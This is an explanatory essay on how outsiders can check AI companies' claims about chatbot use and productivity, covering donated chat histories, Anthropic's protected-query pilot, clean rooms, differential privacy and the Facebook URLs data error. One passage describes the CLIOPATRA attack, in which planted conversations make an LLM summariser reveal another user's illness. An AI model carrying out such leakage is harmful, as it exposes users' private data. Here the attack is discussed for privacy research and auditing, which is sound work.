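Microsoft let its engineers choose whether to use two AI coding agents it rolled out in early 2026, which made the tools' effect on productivity harder to measure. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that adopters had 24% more pull requests accepted than they would have had without the tools. Their data covered tens of thousands of engineers and showed who could have used one of the tools but didn't. But engineers who already produced more code were more likely to try that tool, as were those whose colleagues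 used it. Random assignment would have balanced such differences on average, including those that researchers don't know how to measure and so can't adjust for statistically.

Outside events occasionally create a similar test, as when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3 points).

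That is weak evidence that the better model made no difference, because the measure had little room to improve. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had about 93% of their pull requests accepted within a week. In a sample from the study, the people who wrote the pull requests had accepted 95% of them themselves. A good trial therefore also needs an outcome that has room to change and that staff can't easily inflate.

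For AI research, managers could list planned projects and rate their value before anyone knows who will get the new model. Reviewers who don't know which group did the work could then judge what each group finished. The time saved on the listed projects would give a cautious estimate, since it leaves out any work added later. A blind rating of everything each group produced would include valuable new work, without counting tasks worth doing only because the model makes them quick as full gains. If the company published these measures before the trial began, it couldn't switch to a more flattering one, such as lines of code, after seeing disappointing results.

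The records from such a trial would still be private, so outsiders would need access to the random assignments and the results. Companies can grant such access. For example, the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gave researchers two years of anonymized engineering and AI-tool data from around the time of its "2×" mandate. The company gave its developers AI tools without token budgets, and the researchers warn that the results are better read as an upper bound than as typical of the industry.

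## Outside studies of real conversations with AI

Outside researchers can check a company's account of how people use AI by collecting conversations from users or by asking the company to analyze its own records. Researchers who collect conversations can read them in full, but the users who agree to take part may be unusual. Asking the company avoids this problem because its records cover ordinary users, but the researchers can't read those records themselves.

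Until recently, outside researchers had little data on real-world AI use. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that AI companies let researchers test their products but gave them no information about how people used them. It called this the "use case information gap". Studies that close the gap can test claims about what people use AI for, but like the companies' own usage data, they are weaker evidence of the quality of the resulting work.

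### What a work filter removes

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched the AI Observatory in August 2026. It pools seven datasets that earlier projects collected with users' consent. According to Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, it contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

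The researchers used this collection to test a filter that Anthropic has applied to limit its analysis to work. The filter would have removed 48% of the conversations, and these differed in kind from the rest. Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares two groups of conversations by topic. Harassment and hate appeared in 27.5% of conversations in one group and 5.66% in the other, sexual content in 16.7% and 2.4%, and health and relationships in 44.2% and 31.2%. The post says Anthropic published the lower figures. They seem more likely to describe the conversations the filter kept, and the higher figures those it removed, since the researchers applied the filter to their own data.

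On that reading, the effect of the filter is easy to calculate. Harassment and hate appeared in

0.48 × 27.5% + 0.52 × 5.66% ≈ 16%

of all the conversations, but a report on the filtered data would put the share below 6%. Health and relationships would fall only from 37% to 31%. The filter is reasonable for a study of work, but anyone who took the result as a picture of all use would greatly underestimate some kinds of harmful content.

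These figures describe the filter's effect on the Observatory's data, which comes from volunteers' conversations with dozens of models. They don't measure how people use Claude. Claude's users may have fewer personal conversations, or less hostile ones, and the filter might remove a fifth of their chats or well over half. Anthropic's own figure for personal use rises to just under 50% of chats at weekends, which is close to 48%, but the samples and definitions differ too much for the similarity to confirm either number.

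### Opt-in and shared conversations

According to Ready Thoughts, one of the Observatory's seven datasets is WildChat, which many researchers use because it is large and public. The Allen Institute for AI created it by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and asking users to agree twice to the release of their conversations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The extended version covers April 2023 to July 2025 and is big enough for studies of single countries, such as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analysed 37,845 conversations.

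People who find a chatbot on a site for developers probably know more about technology than most users. They also know before they type that strangers may read the conversation, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) warns that people can behave differently when they are observed. Anonymity may have the opposite effect, by attracting people who want to write things they wouldn't write from an account in their own name. One public version of WildChat also leaves out conversations that software flagged as toxic, so a researcher who used it to measure harassment would repeat the problem with the work filter.

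Other researchers collect conversations that users have already made public. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 of them from five platforms. These users were probably not thinking about researchers when they typed, but they chose what to share after seeing how the conversation went. Impressive, funny and outrageous answers are therefore likely to be overrepresented, and conversations about medical worries are likely to be rare.

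ShareChat also provides little evidence about Claude. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted 911 Claude conversations among the 129,584 (0.7%) in a version of the dataset filtered by language. It excluded them from its main analysis because their format was incompatible with the rest.

### Donated histories

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people for their whole chat history. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant exported their complete history from ChatGPT, and a program on their device removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers obtained 202,590 conversations, dating from December 2022 to February 2026.

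The researchers labelled the conversations partly with prompts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, so that they could compare their results with the companies'. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in every country, while work and coursework each made up about a fifth overall. OpenAI had reported that work accounted for 27% of ChatGPT use worldwide. The donated histories, which OpenAI didn't select, therefore support its broader claim that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work.

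The exact shares are less reliable. In India, work accounted for 18.5% of conversations, but the participants included many students and few salaried office workers, so one would expect a lower figure. Two-thirds of all participants were men. The sample is also smaller than the number of conversations suggests, since the 29,451 conversations from Pakistan came from 206 people, only 50 of them women. Coursework made up 33% of the women's conversations and 21% of the men's, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference, because a few heavy users can shift either figure.

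Complete histories also show how individuals change. The share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. An influx of new kinds of users could have caused this rise, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. Among these users, the share rose by 13.7 percentage points. One of the researchers read 100 conversations containing feelings or reflections from each country and found that nearly all also contained a request for information, advice or help with a task.

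The time at which people agree to take part explains much of the difference between these sources.

| Source | When people choose to take part | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in chatbot, such as WildChat | Before they type | Technical users; more casual and creative use; awareness of being observed |
| Publicly shared chats, such as ShareChat | After they see the conversation | Striking or amusing answers; few private matters |
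| Donated histories | After months or years of use | People willing to sell their history, who can delete chats first |
| Continuing paid or volunteer panels | Before at least some of the conversations | People comfortable with long-term observation |

Donated histories probably give the most natural picture of each person, because participants had most of these conversations before they knew a researcher would read them. Researchers can adjust such a sample for age and gender, but not easily for willingness to donate, since they know nothing about the conversations of people who refused.

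Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a much larger panel, covering a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States who opted in. Its results show that how a topic is defined can matter as much as who is sampled. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but the share rose to 22% when a classifier counted every conversation about health, including emotional support.

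Studies differ even in what they count as a conversation. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), which used histories from 2,626 paid US participants, split long sessions wherever the topic seemed to change. Anthropic assigns each conversation to a single group, although it estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. A session with questions about a rash and then a spreadsheet could therefore count as two conversations in the 2026 paper but one in Anthropic's analysis.

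### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Public datasets contain so little Claude use that outsiders depend heavily on Anthropic's records. In 2026 the company let three outside groups use protected queries: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. In a protected query, an outsider designs an analysis, and the company runs it on its own data and returns only aggregates. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

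Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the process, which began in February. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted that had expertise it lacked. Each group proposed research questions and turned them into questions Claude could answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user. Anthropic staff helped word the questions so that Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio, could run them.

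The groups then tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. After the groups made final changes, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions. The company ran the approved versions on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, and METR studied Claude Code sessions from before and after a model release. All the conversations came from individual users, because Anthropic left out business accounts and software that connects to Claude directly. METR's sample included only users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

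The researchers received counts and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Before sharing the descriptions, Anthropic staff read all of them and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, covering about 3% to 4% of conversations. They told the researchers why. Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results, and the specialists spent two weeks trying without success.

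Anthropic's contracts limited its review rights to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information and research accuracy. Accuracy is the loosest of these grounds, since a company could use it to object to an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to descriptions of its tool. It has published the data the groups received, so anyone can repeat the later calculations.

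*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford study (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes the material Anthropic removed as conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. But Anthropic says it kept most of the groups that described misuse, and redacted only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. The study's description could therefore mislead anyone who wants to use the data to study misuse.

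### The early findings

In the Stanford study, Claude sorted tasks into four levels, from trivial to high-stakes, according to whether mistakes could be undone, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. In 56% of cases, the task fell in the top two levels, which cover work that affects other people, is hard to undo or could have serious consequences.

According to Anthropic's summary, over half of Claude conversations involved such work, but this figure uses the wrong denominator. The four levels add up to 100% only because they leave out the 34% of conversations with no task to assess. The share of all conversations is 0.66 × 56%, or about 37%. Stanford's figure for teaching needs a similar correction. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues assessed, but they had screened out roughly 30% in which the user wasn't trying to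 learn. The 117,544 conversations with teaching are 47% of the total. Readers can make both corrections from the numbers the study reports.

Shao and colleagues also found that conversations were longer when more was at stake, averaging 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for trivial ones. A computer can count turns, so the lengths don't depend on Claude's judgment. But the researchers received tables that compared only two features at a time, so they couldn't check, for example, whether high-stakes legal questions led to longer conversations than trivial legal ones. Part of the gap may therefore exist because subjects like law and business take longer to discuss.

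Oxford and METR were still completing their analyses when Anthropic described the pilot in August. Oxford's early results show that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. That could be a real effect, but Claude rated both sides of each conversation, and a generally friendly exchange could have led it to rate both highly. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. The estimates could still be consistently too high, as with the transcripts of METR's own staff.

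The pilot let outsiders decide what to measure, a decision the company usually makes. They still had to trust that Anthropic drew the samples at random, excluded only what it said it had excluded, and ran the questions as written.

### Errors that outsiders can't see

Misclassification was a more immediate problem than dishonesty. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own teams deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do that with Claude data because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

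Small error rates can badly distort the figures for uncommon behaviour. If p is the true share of conversations with some feature, s is the chance that the model judge detects it and f is the chance of a false alarm, then

reported share = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 2% of conversations contain serious flattery, and the judge detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary conversations. The reported share will be 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Readers who saw only this total and a fluent description of the category would have no reason to suspect the error, but they would soon notice it if they read a sample of what was flagged, because most of those conversations wouldn't contain serious flattery.

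Researchers who know s and f can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Outside researchers can measure the judge's detection and false alarm rates on WildChat by reading the conversations, but the rates may be different for Claude. If the judge gave false alarms in only 1% of WildChat conversations, the corrected share would be (6.7 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 6.4%, which is hardly better than the uncorrected 6.7%. Anthropic found this kind of mismatch when some questions that worked well on WildChat, which has more casual and creative use, produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

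Stanford's checks were also limited. For each question, the researchers labelled 10 WildChat conversations. Their labels initially matched Claude's 56% of the time, so they revised the questions until agreement reached 100% on the same conversations. That result is weaker evidence than a perfect score on ten new conversations, which a judge that was right only 74% of the time would still get about once in 20 attempts.

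The researchers then ran their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and calculated how evenly the answers were spread across the categories, using

H_norm = H / log K

where H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread, and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. This rules out a question that puts everything in one category, but it provides no evidence that the labels are correct. A judge that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

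Errors can also count against the company. Anthropic warns the outside groups that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where the assistant behaved well. The instructions for naming groups of conversations also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Tamkin and colleagues' accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic says that nobody should cite those results to support judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

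Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic was probably right, but Oxford could not compare the descriptions with the conversations.

Donated conversations could help solve this problem. Researchers could ask consenting Claude users for their histories, label a sample themselves and have Anthropic run the same questions on it. With 500 conversations, they could measure an overall error rate of 10% to within about 2.6 percentage points. The sample would have the usual biases of donated data, but the conversations would be real and would probably reveal the worst mistakes. Estimating false alarms and missed cases separately would take more conversations, especially for rare behaviour.

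### Clean rooms and "eyes-off" analysis

OpenAI and Microsoft have used similar protections for studies that their own researchers helped to design. In September 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced what the company called the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use. The study used a data clean room, a secure system that lets researchers analyze data without seeing individual records. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains that each query needed advance approval and that researchers could get results only for groups of at least 100 users.

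A clean room protects the records that enter it, but readers also need to know which records the company left out. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI excluded business and education accounts, deleted and banned accounts, users who weren't logged in, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of training. Excluding banned accounts probably removed some of the most serious misuse, so the study can't show how common misuse is.

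Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions with M365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. The analysis ran in an "eyes-off" environment, where no person could read the raw data. Microsoft's privacy and compliance staff reviewed the aggregates before releasing them.

| | Anthropic pilot | OpenAI clean room | Microsoft "eyes-off" analysis |
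|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | Stanford, Oxford and METR | OpenAI and its academic co-authors | Microsoft |
| Whose conversations | Individual Claude users | Individual ChatGPT users | Mostly people at work |
| Smallest group reported | Minimum numbers of users and conversations | 100 users | 5 users from 5 customer organizations |
| Notable exclusions | Business accounts | Business accounts, under-18s, banned accounts | Educational institutions, data under EU storage rules |

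The results vary greatly by product. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot chat use is for work, while OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is 27%. Both figures could be accurate, but neither would support a general statement about how people use AI.

Microsoft also used WildChat to help develop its categories and to refine its classifier. The public dataset has therefore become a common test for methods used on private data, although few companies have users like WildChat's. If an unusual feature of WildChat misled researchers at both Microsoft and Stanford, their studies could agree because they share the same mistake.

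### Meta's 2020 election studies

Researchers have more experience of such partnerships with social media companies. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. The academics had the final say over their papers' conclusions. Meta gave up any right to block a paper because of its findings, but its staff handled the raw data.

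Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and published his assessment in the journal *Science* in 2023. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't consider the project a model for future collaborations. In his view, the academics had "independence by permission". Meta had decided to allow the work, and its staff knew the data much better than the academics, who couldn't ask for records they didn't know existed.

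Wagner's phrase also fits Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic selected the groups, paid for the analysis, made the final decision on what data to share and can decide whether to repeat the pilot. A company with that control can favour researchers whose questions it finds comfortable, and researchers who hope to return may avoid uncomfortable questions even if nobody asks them to. This doesn't show that the pilot's results are wrong.

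A later dispute about the Meta studies concerned conditions on the platform during the research. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Guess and colleagues reported an experiment that ran from late September to late December 2020. Some Facebook users kept the usual algorithmically ordered feed, while others saw posts in chronological order. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so a reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm reduced misinformation.

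In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* that Meta had temporarily made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, which affected the comparison group in the middle of the experiment. For example, untrustworthy sources might supply 4% of posts under both the chronological feed and the normal algorithm, but 3% under the emergency version. If the emergency version ran throughout the experiment, the algorithm would appear to cut such content by a quarter, even though it normally makes no difference.

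Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that their paper had already warned the findings might have differed at another time or with a different algorithm. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because random assignment made it a sound test of the feed Meta was running at the time. Bagchi and colleagues were also right that many readers would have taken it as a test of Facebook's normal feed.

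AI companies change their products often, so a study of usage data could easily run into the same problem. METR knew about the model release in the middle of its sample because Anthropic had chosen the dates around it. Smaller changes, such as a new rule about what Claude refuses to discuss, are harder for outsiders to notice. A dated list of these changes would help researchers tell whether a shift in the conversations came from users or from the company.

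## Releasing usage statistics without exposing users

A company that publishes usage statistics, or lets outsiders run protected queries, has to make sure nobody can use the results to learn what a particular person typed. It does this by removing or blurring details, some of which an outsider may need to check a claim.

### Why removing names isn't enough

The details people describe often reveal who they are. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of its interviews with 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists. A scientist who talks about an unusual experiment may be easy to identify from published papers, even if the transcript doesn't name them. The participants had agreed to take part, but Li (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full consent process.

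Statistics can also expose people, especially in combination. Suppose a company reports in one table that 312 users in a town asked about bankruptcy, and in another that 311 did, excluding dentists. If the town has only one dentist, anyone who compares the tables can tell that the dentist asked about bankruptcy.

Leaving out small numbers doesn't always help, because readers can sometimes work them out. In Anthropic's example, if 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. The company also thinks an intruder would gain little by combining its studies, because each uses a new random sample from a different period. It would reconsider if it followed the same users over time. Such a study would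 be useful to a verifier because it could help show whether a model had improved or its users had changed.

### What minimum group sizes hide

The simplest protection is suppression, which means dropping groups that are too small, as Clio does. If each group must have at least 50 conversations, a study of 250,000 conversations can't report any use that makes up less than 0.02% of them.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves an attempt to make a weapon. The sample will contain about 25 of these, too few for the study to report, even if the product handles 100 million conversations a month and so has about 10,000 such attempts every month. A sample ten times as large would contain about 250, enough to report if the system grouped them together.

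Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for its own safety investigations, it switches off the minimum sizes and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. Anthropic's staff can therefore find misuse that outside researchers using the same tool can't, and a dangerous use may exist even if no published category mentions it. Anthropic could at least publish how many conversations it suppressed, which would show how much use is missing from the results.

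Suppression doesn't guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that someone who planted conversations could often make the summaries reveal another user's illness. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting conversations and few planted ones would survive random sampling. *CLIOPATRA* argues that a study's researchers, or people they know, might know the timing, and that the pilot's privacy audit didn't rule this out. The dispute is hard to settle because Clio's protections depend partly on how well its models follow instructions, and nobody can put a firm limit on how much they might leak.

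### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a limit. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The condition must hold whichever dataset has the extra record. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. If δ is zero, adding a person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

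For a count, a company can meet this condition with the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one record can change the count. The probability of a given amount of noise falls by a factor of e each time the amount grows by b. Adding or removing a record shifts the count by at most Δ, so it changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · b.

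Suppose a company wants to protect everything a user has written, so each "record" is all of one user's conversations. If each user can contribute up to 50 conversations and ε is 1, the noise has a scale of 50 and a standard deviation of about 71. It is within 150 of zero about 95% of the time. Noise of that size barely affects a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 100 useless. The published figure for a count of 100 would be negative about 7% of the time, and a category with no conversations would appear to have 100 or more just as often.

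The table shows how much less noise the company would need if it protected only single conversations, again with ε = 1.

| True count | Noise when protecting one conversation | Noise when protecting a user with up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 71% |

(Noise is one standard deviation, as a percentage of the true count.)

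Protecting each conversation separately does little for people who use a chatbot every day. If each conversation has an ε of 1, someone with 50 conversations is guaranteed only an ε of 50, which is no real protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) addresses this by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise, with any larger total scaled down to the cap.

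A low cap reduces the noise but can badly distort the results. Suppose 900 people have five conversations each, none about coding, and 100 people have 100 each, all about coding. Coding makes up 69% of the conversations, but only 18% with a cap of 10 per person. A reader who doesn't know the cap could easily misinterpret the lower figure, so the company should publish the cap. Doing so reveals nothing about users if the company chose the cap without looking at the data.

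### The privacy budget

If a company added fresh noise to every answer without limiting the number of questions, an outsider could ask for the same count 10,000 times and average the answers. The noise would mostly cancel out, and its standard deviation would fall from 71 to about 0.7. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε values of successive answers. The company sets a maximum total, known as the privacy budget, and stops answering when the total reaches that limit.

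A total budget of 1 allows one question with an ε of 1, or 20 questions with an ε of 0.05 each. With 20 questions, the noise in each answer in the earlier example would have a scale of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400. A count of 10,000 that was accurate to within about 1% would typically be off by 14%.

Outsiders' checks on a company's figures can use the same privacy budget as the company's own report. Recalculating a ratio from published numbers uses none of it, because no further calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its protection. But counting the original records again under a different definition of success does use some. If the company has used the whole budget on its own report, it can't provide the new count without weakening its privacy promise. It would be sensible to reserve part of the budget for outsiders before publishing anything.

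### Private summaries of chatbot use

Google researchers built Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. It groups similar conversations using a differentially private version of k-means, then adds noise to the size of each group and discards the groups that appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model labels each one with up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model describes each group using only the most common keywords.

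Clio's descriptions can be more detailed than Urania's because the model that writes them reads summaries of individual conversations. But that model has to be trusted to leave out private details, which Urania's model never receives. Tamkin and colleagues chose Clio's approach partly because formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the privacy guarantee reduces topic coverage by running Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public chats. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. Coverage fell to 8% at the strongest setting, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The ε values at the weakest setting add up to about 17, so one conversation could in principle make a result 24 million times as likely, although the actual leakage may be far smaller.

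A model judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model judge also gave both systems' summaries an average score below 1.4 out of 5. For a verifier, the lost topics are a bigger concern than the writing. (One of the researchers behind Urania also worked on *CLIOPATRA*, so the criticism of Clio comes partly from the developers of an alternative.)

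Google has since used Urania with much stronger privacy on a larger dataset. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. A large dataset makes strong privacy easier, because the noise needed for a count doesn't grow with the number of conversations. The guarantee still covers only single conversations. For someone with 50 of them, the limit would be an ε of 2, so together they could make a result up to about 7 times more likely.

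The noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories, such as the length of their prompts. The researchers also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

Noise affected the results, but so did selection, which differential privacy doesn't protect against. To study leisure use, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only the groups that matched trends they had already found in the press, on social media and in blog posts. The 375 groups they kept are good evidence that people followed those trends, but they can't show what share of all leisure use the trends accounted for.

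Urania also isn't well suited to tracking change. It forms its groups from the data, so a group in one report may not correspond to any group in the next. Razeghi's method measures a list of concepts fixed in advance, which makes repeated measurements comparable. It also uses software to check that every number, comparison and ranking in the written summary matches the noisy figures. This would catch exaggerations in a model's summary but not errors in the underlying records.

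### Synthetic data and verification servers

Statisticians have developed another approach for confidential records. The organization that holds the records fits a statistical model to them and uses it to generate synthetic data, which are artificial records with similar patterns that researchers can explore freely. But the model may have missed a real pattern or created a false one, so researchers need to check their findings. A verification server tests a finding on the real records and returns a limited answer.

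Suppose a researcher studying a company's synthetic coding logs finds that the success rate on long tasks rose by 10 percentage points after a new model came out. The researcher asks whether the rise in the real logs was at least 5 points. The server can divide the real users at random into 50 groups and count the groups where the success rate rose by at least 5 points. Each user belongs to only one group, so nobody can change the count by more than one, however many conversations they had. With ε = 1, the noise the server adds to the count has a scale of 1. If 46 groups pass the test, the server will usually report a number between 43 and 49.

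This is far less noise than in the earlier example, but each group contains only a fiftieth of the users. If the groups are small, random variation could hide a real rise in many of them. Every answer also uses some of the privacy budget.

Synthetic data are a poor way to look for rare misuse. Faithfully reproducing a handful of unusual conversations could expose the people who had them, so a careful company would prevent its generator from doing so. The server also can't correct for records that the company left out of the "real" data. If the omission produces a false finding, the server will confirm it.

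### The Facebook URLs error

Facebook made an error of this kind in a dataset it had protected with differential privacy. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data, Facebook began working with Social Science One, a new consortium that would give academics access to the company's data. The dataset they released in 2020 covered 38 million web addresses that people had publicly shared on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers, according to the announcement quoted in infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*.

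Researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked on or shared each link. According to *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020), the figures were broken down by month, country, age and gender. US figures were also broken down by "political page affinity", an estimate of users' political leanings.

Facebook's guarantee protected single actions, such as one person's click on one link. The noise produced some odd results, such as negative view counts. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* warns that ignoring the noise can make an effect look too small, too large or even reversed, and points researchers to statistical methods that correct for this. These methods were good for handling the noise, but researchers couldn't use them to detect that people were missing from the data.

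On September 10, 2021, Facebook admitted to researchers that the US data it had given them left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. The error affected an unknown number of academic papers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Researchers had been using the data for about two years, Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*.

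Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, was the first to catch the flaw, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* explains that the flaw came to light because Facebook had published a separate transparency report in August. Researchers could compare the report's figures with the dataset.

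The privacy noise didn't cause the omission and couldn't have revealed it. Suppose two million Americans viewed a link, but the dataset included only one million of them. With noise like that in the earlier example, the table might give 1,000,040 views, which wouldn't look wrong. A procedure can fully satisfy differential privacy even when the data leave out half the population.

Noise may even make such errors harder to notice, because researchers can attribute mismatched figures to it. Meta's FAQ discourages them from using other datasets to estimate the true totals, since the datasets measure different things. That is good advice for anyone who needs an exact total, but a rough comparison can show that half the users are missing. Facebook could have made the error much easier to spot by publishing the number of US users the dataset covered. Noise would hardly have affected such a large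 number, and anyone could have compared it with the number of Americans on Facebook.

Some researchers had to qualify work they had already published. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to their paper on Facebook users saying it covered only the half of US users with a political affinity score. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it should have, which counts against the idea that the company was hiding something.

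Even 7% was much too high for Facebook as a whole. In a representative sample of users, the share was 2.5%. The estimate was higher mainly because links needed at least 100 public shares to be included. Among links that people viewed, fake news was more likely to have been shared publicly, so this rule removed relatively little of it. The omission had added 3 percentage points to the estimate, and the threshold, which Facebook had disclosed from the start, added about 4.5.

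The threshold may also have created false trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* found that activity in the dataset followed nearly identical paths in very different countries between 2017 and 2021. It attributed this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which affected how many links reached 100 shares. An apparent surge in early 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, was largely the end of a rise that had started in mid-2019. AI usage reports could have the same problem. If a company doubles its sample but keeps a minimum of 50 conversations, a use that had 30 will have about 60 and appear in the report for the first time, even though it is no more common.

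### Where secure access works better

Strong privacy protections do little to stop outsiders from checking claims about common behaviour. If a company says a third of conversations are about coding, an outsider can check this with noisy counts. The protections make it much harder to check that a dangerous use is rare, that a model judge labelled conversations correctly, or that the same users became more productive over a year. Weakening the protections for everyone would be a poor solution, because a company can't take back data it has published.

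Giving a few people secure access to more detailed data is often better. Meta does this to some extent with its URL data, offering three tables that researchers can download and six that they can analyze only in a closed environment. An AI company could go further by letting approved researchers read sensitive records on its premises and checking only the results they want to publish. In the earlier example, a researcher could read all 25 suppressed conversations about weapons and report whether the model had given any real help, without publishing any user's words.

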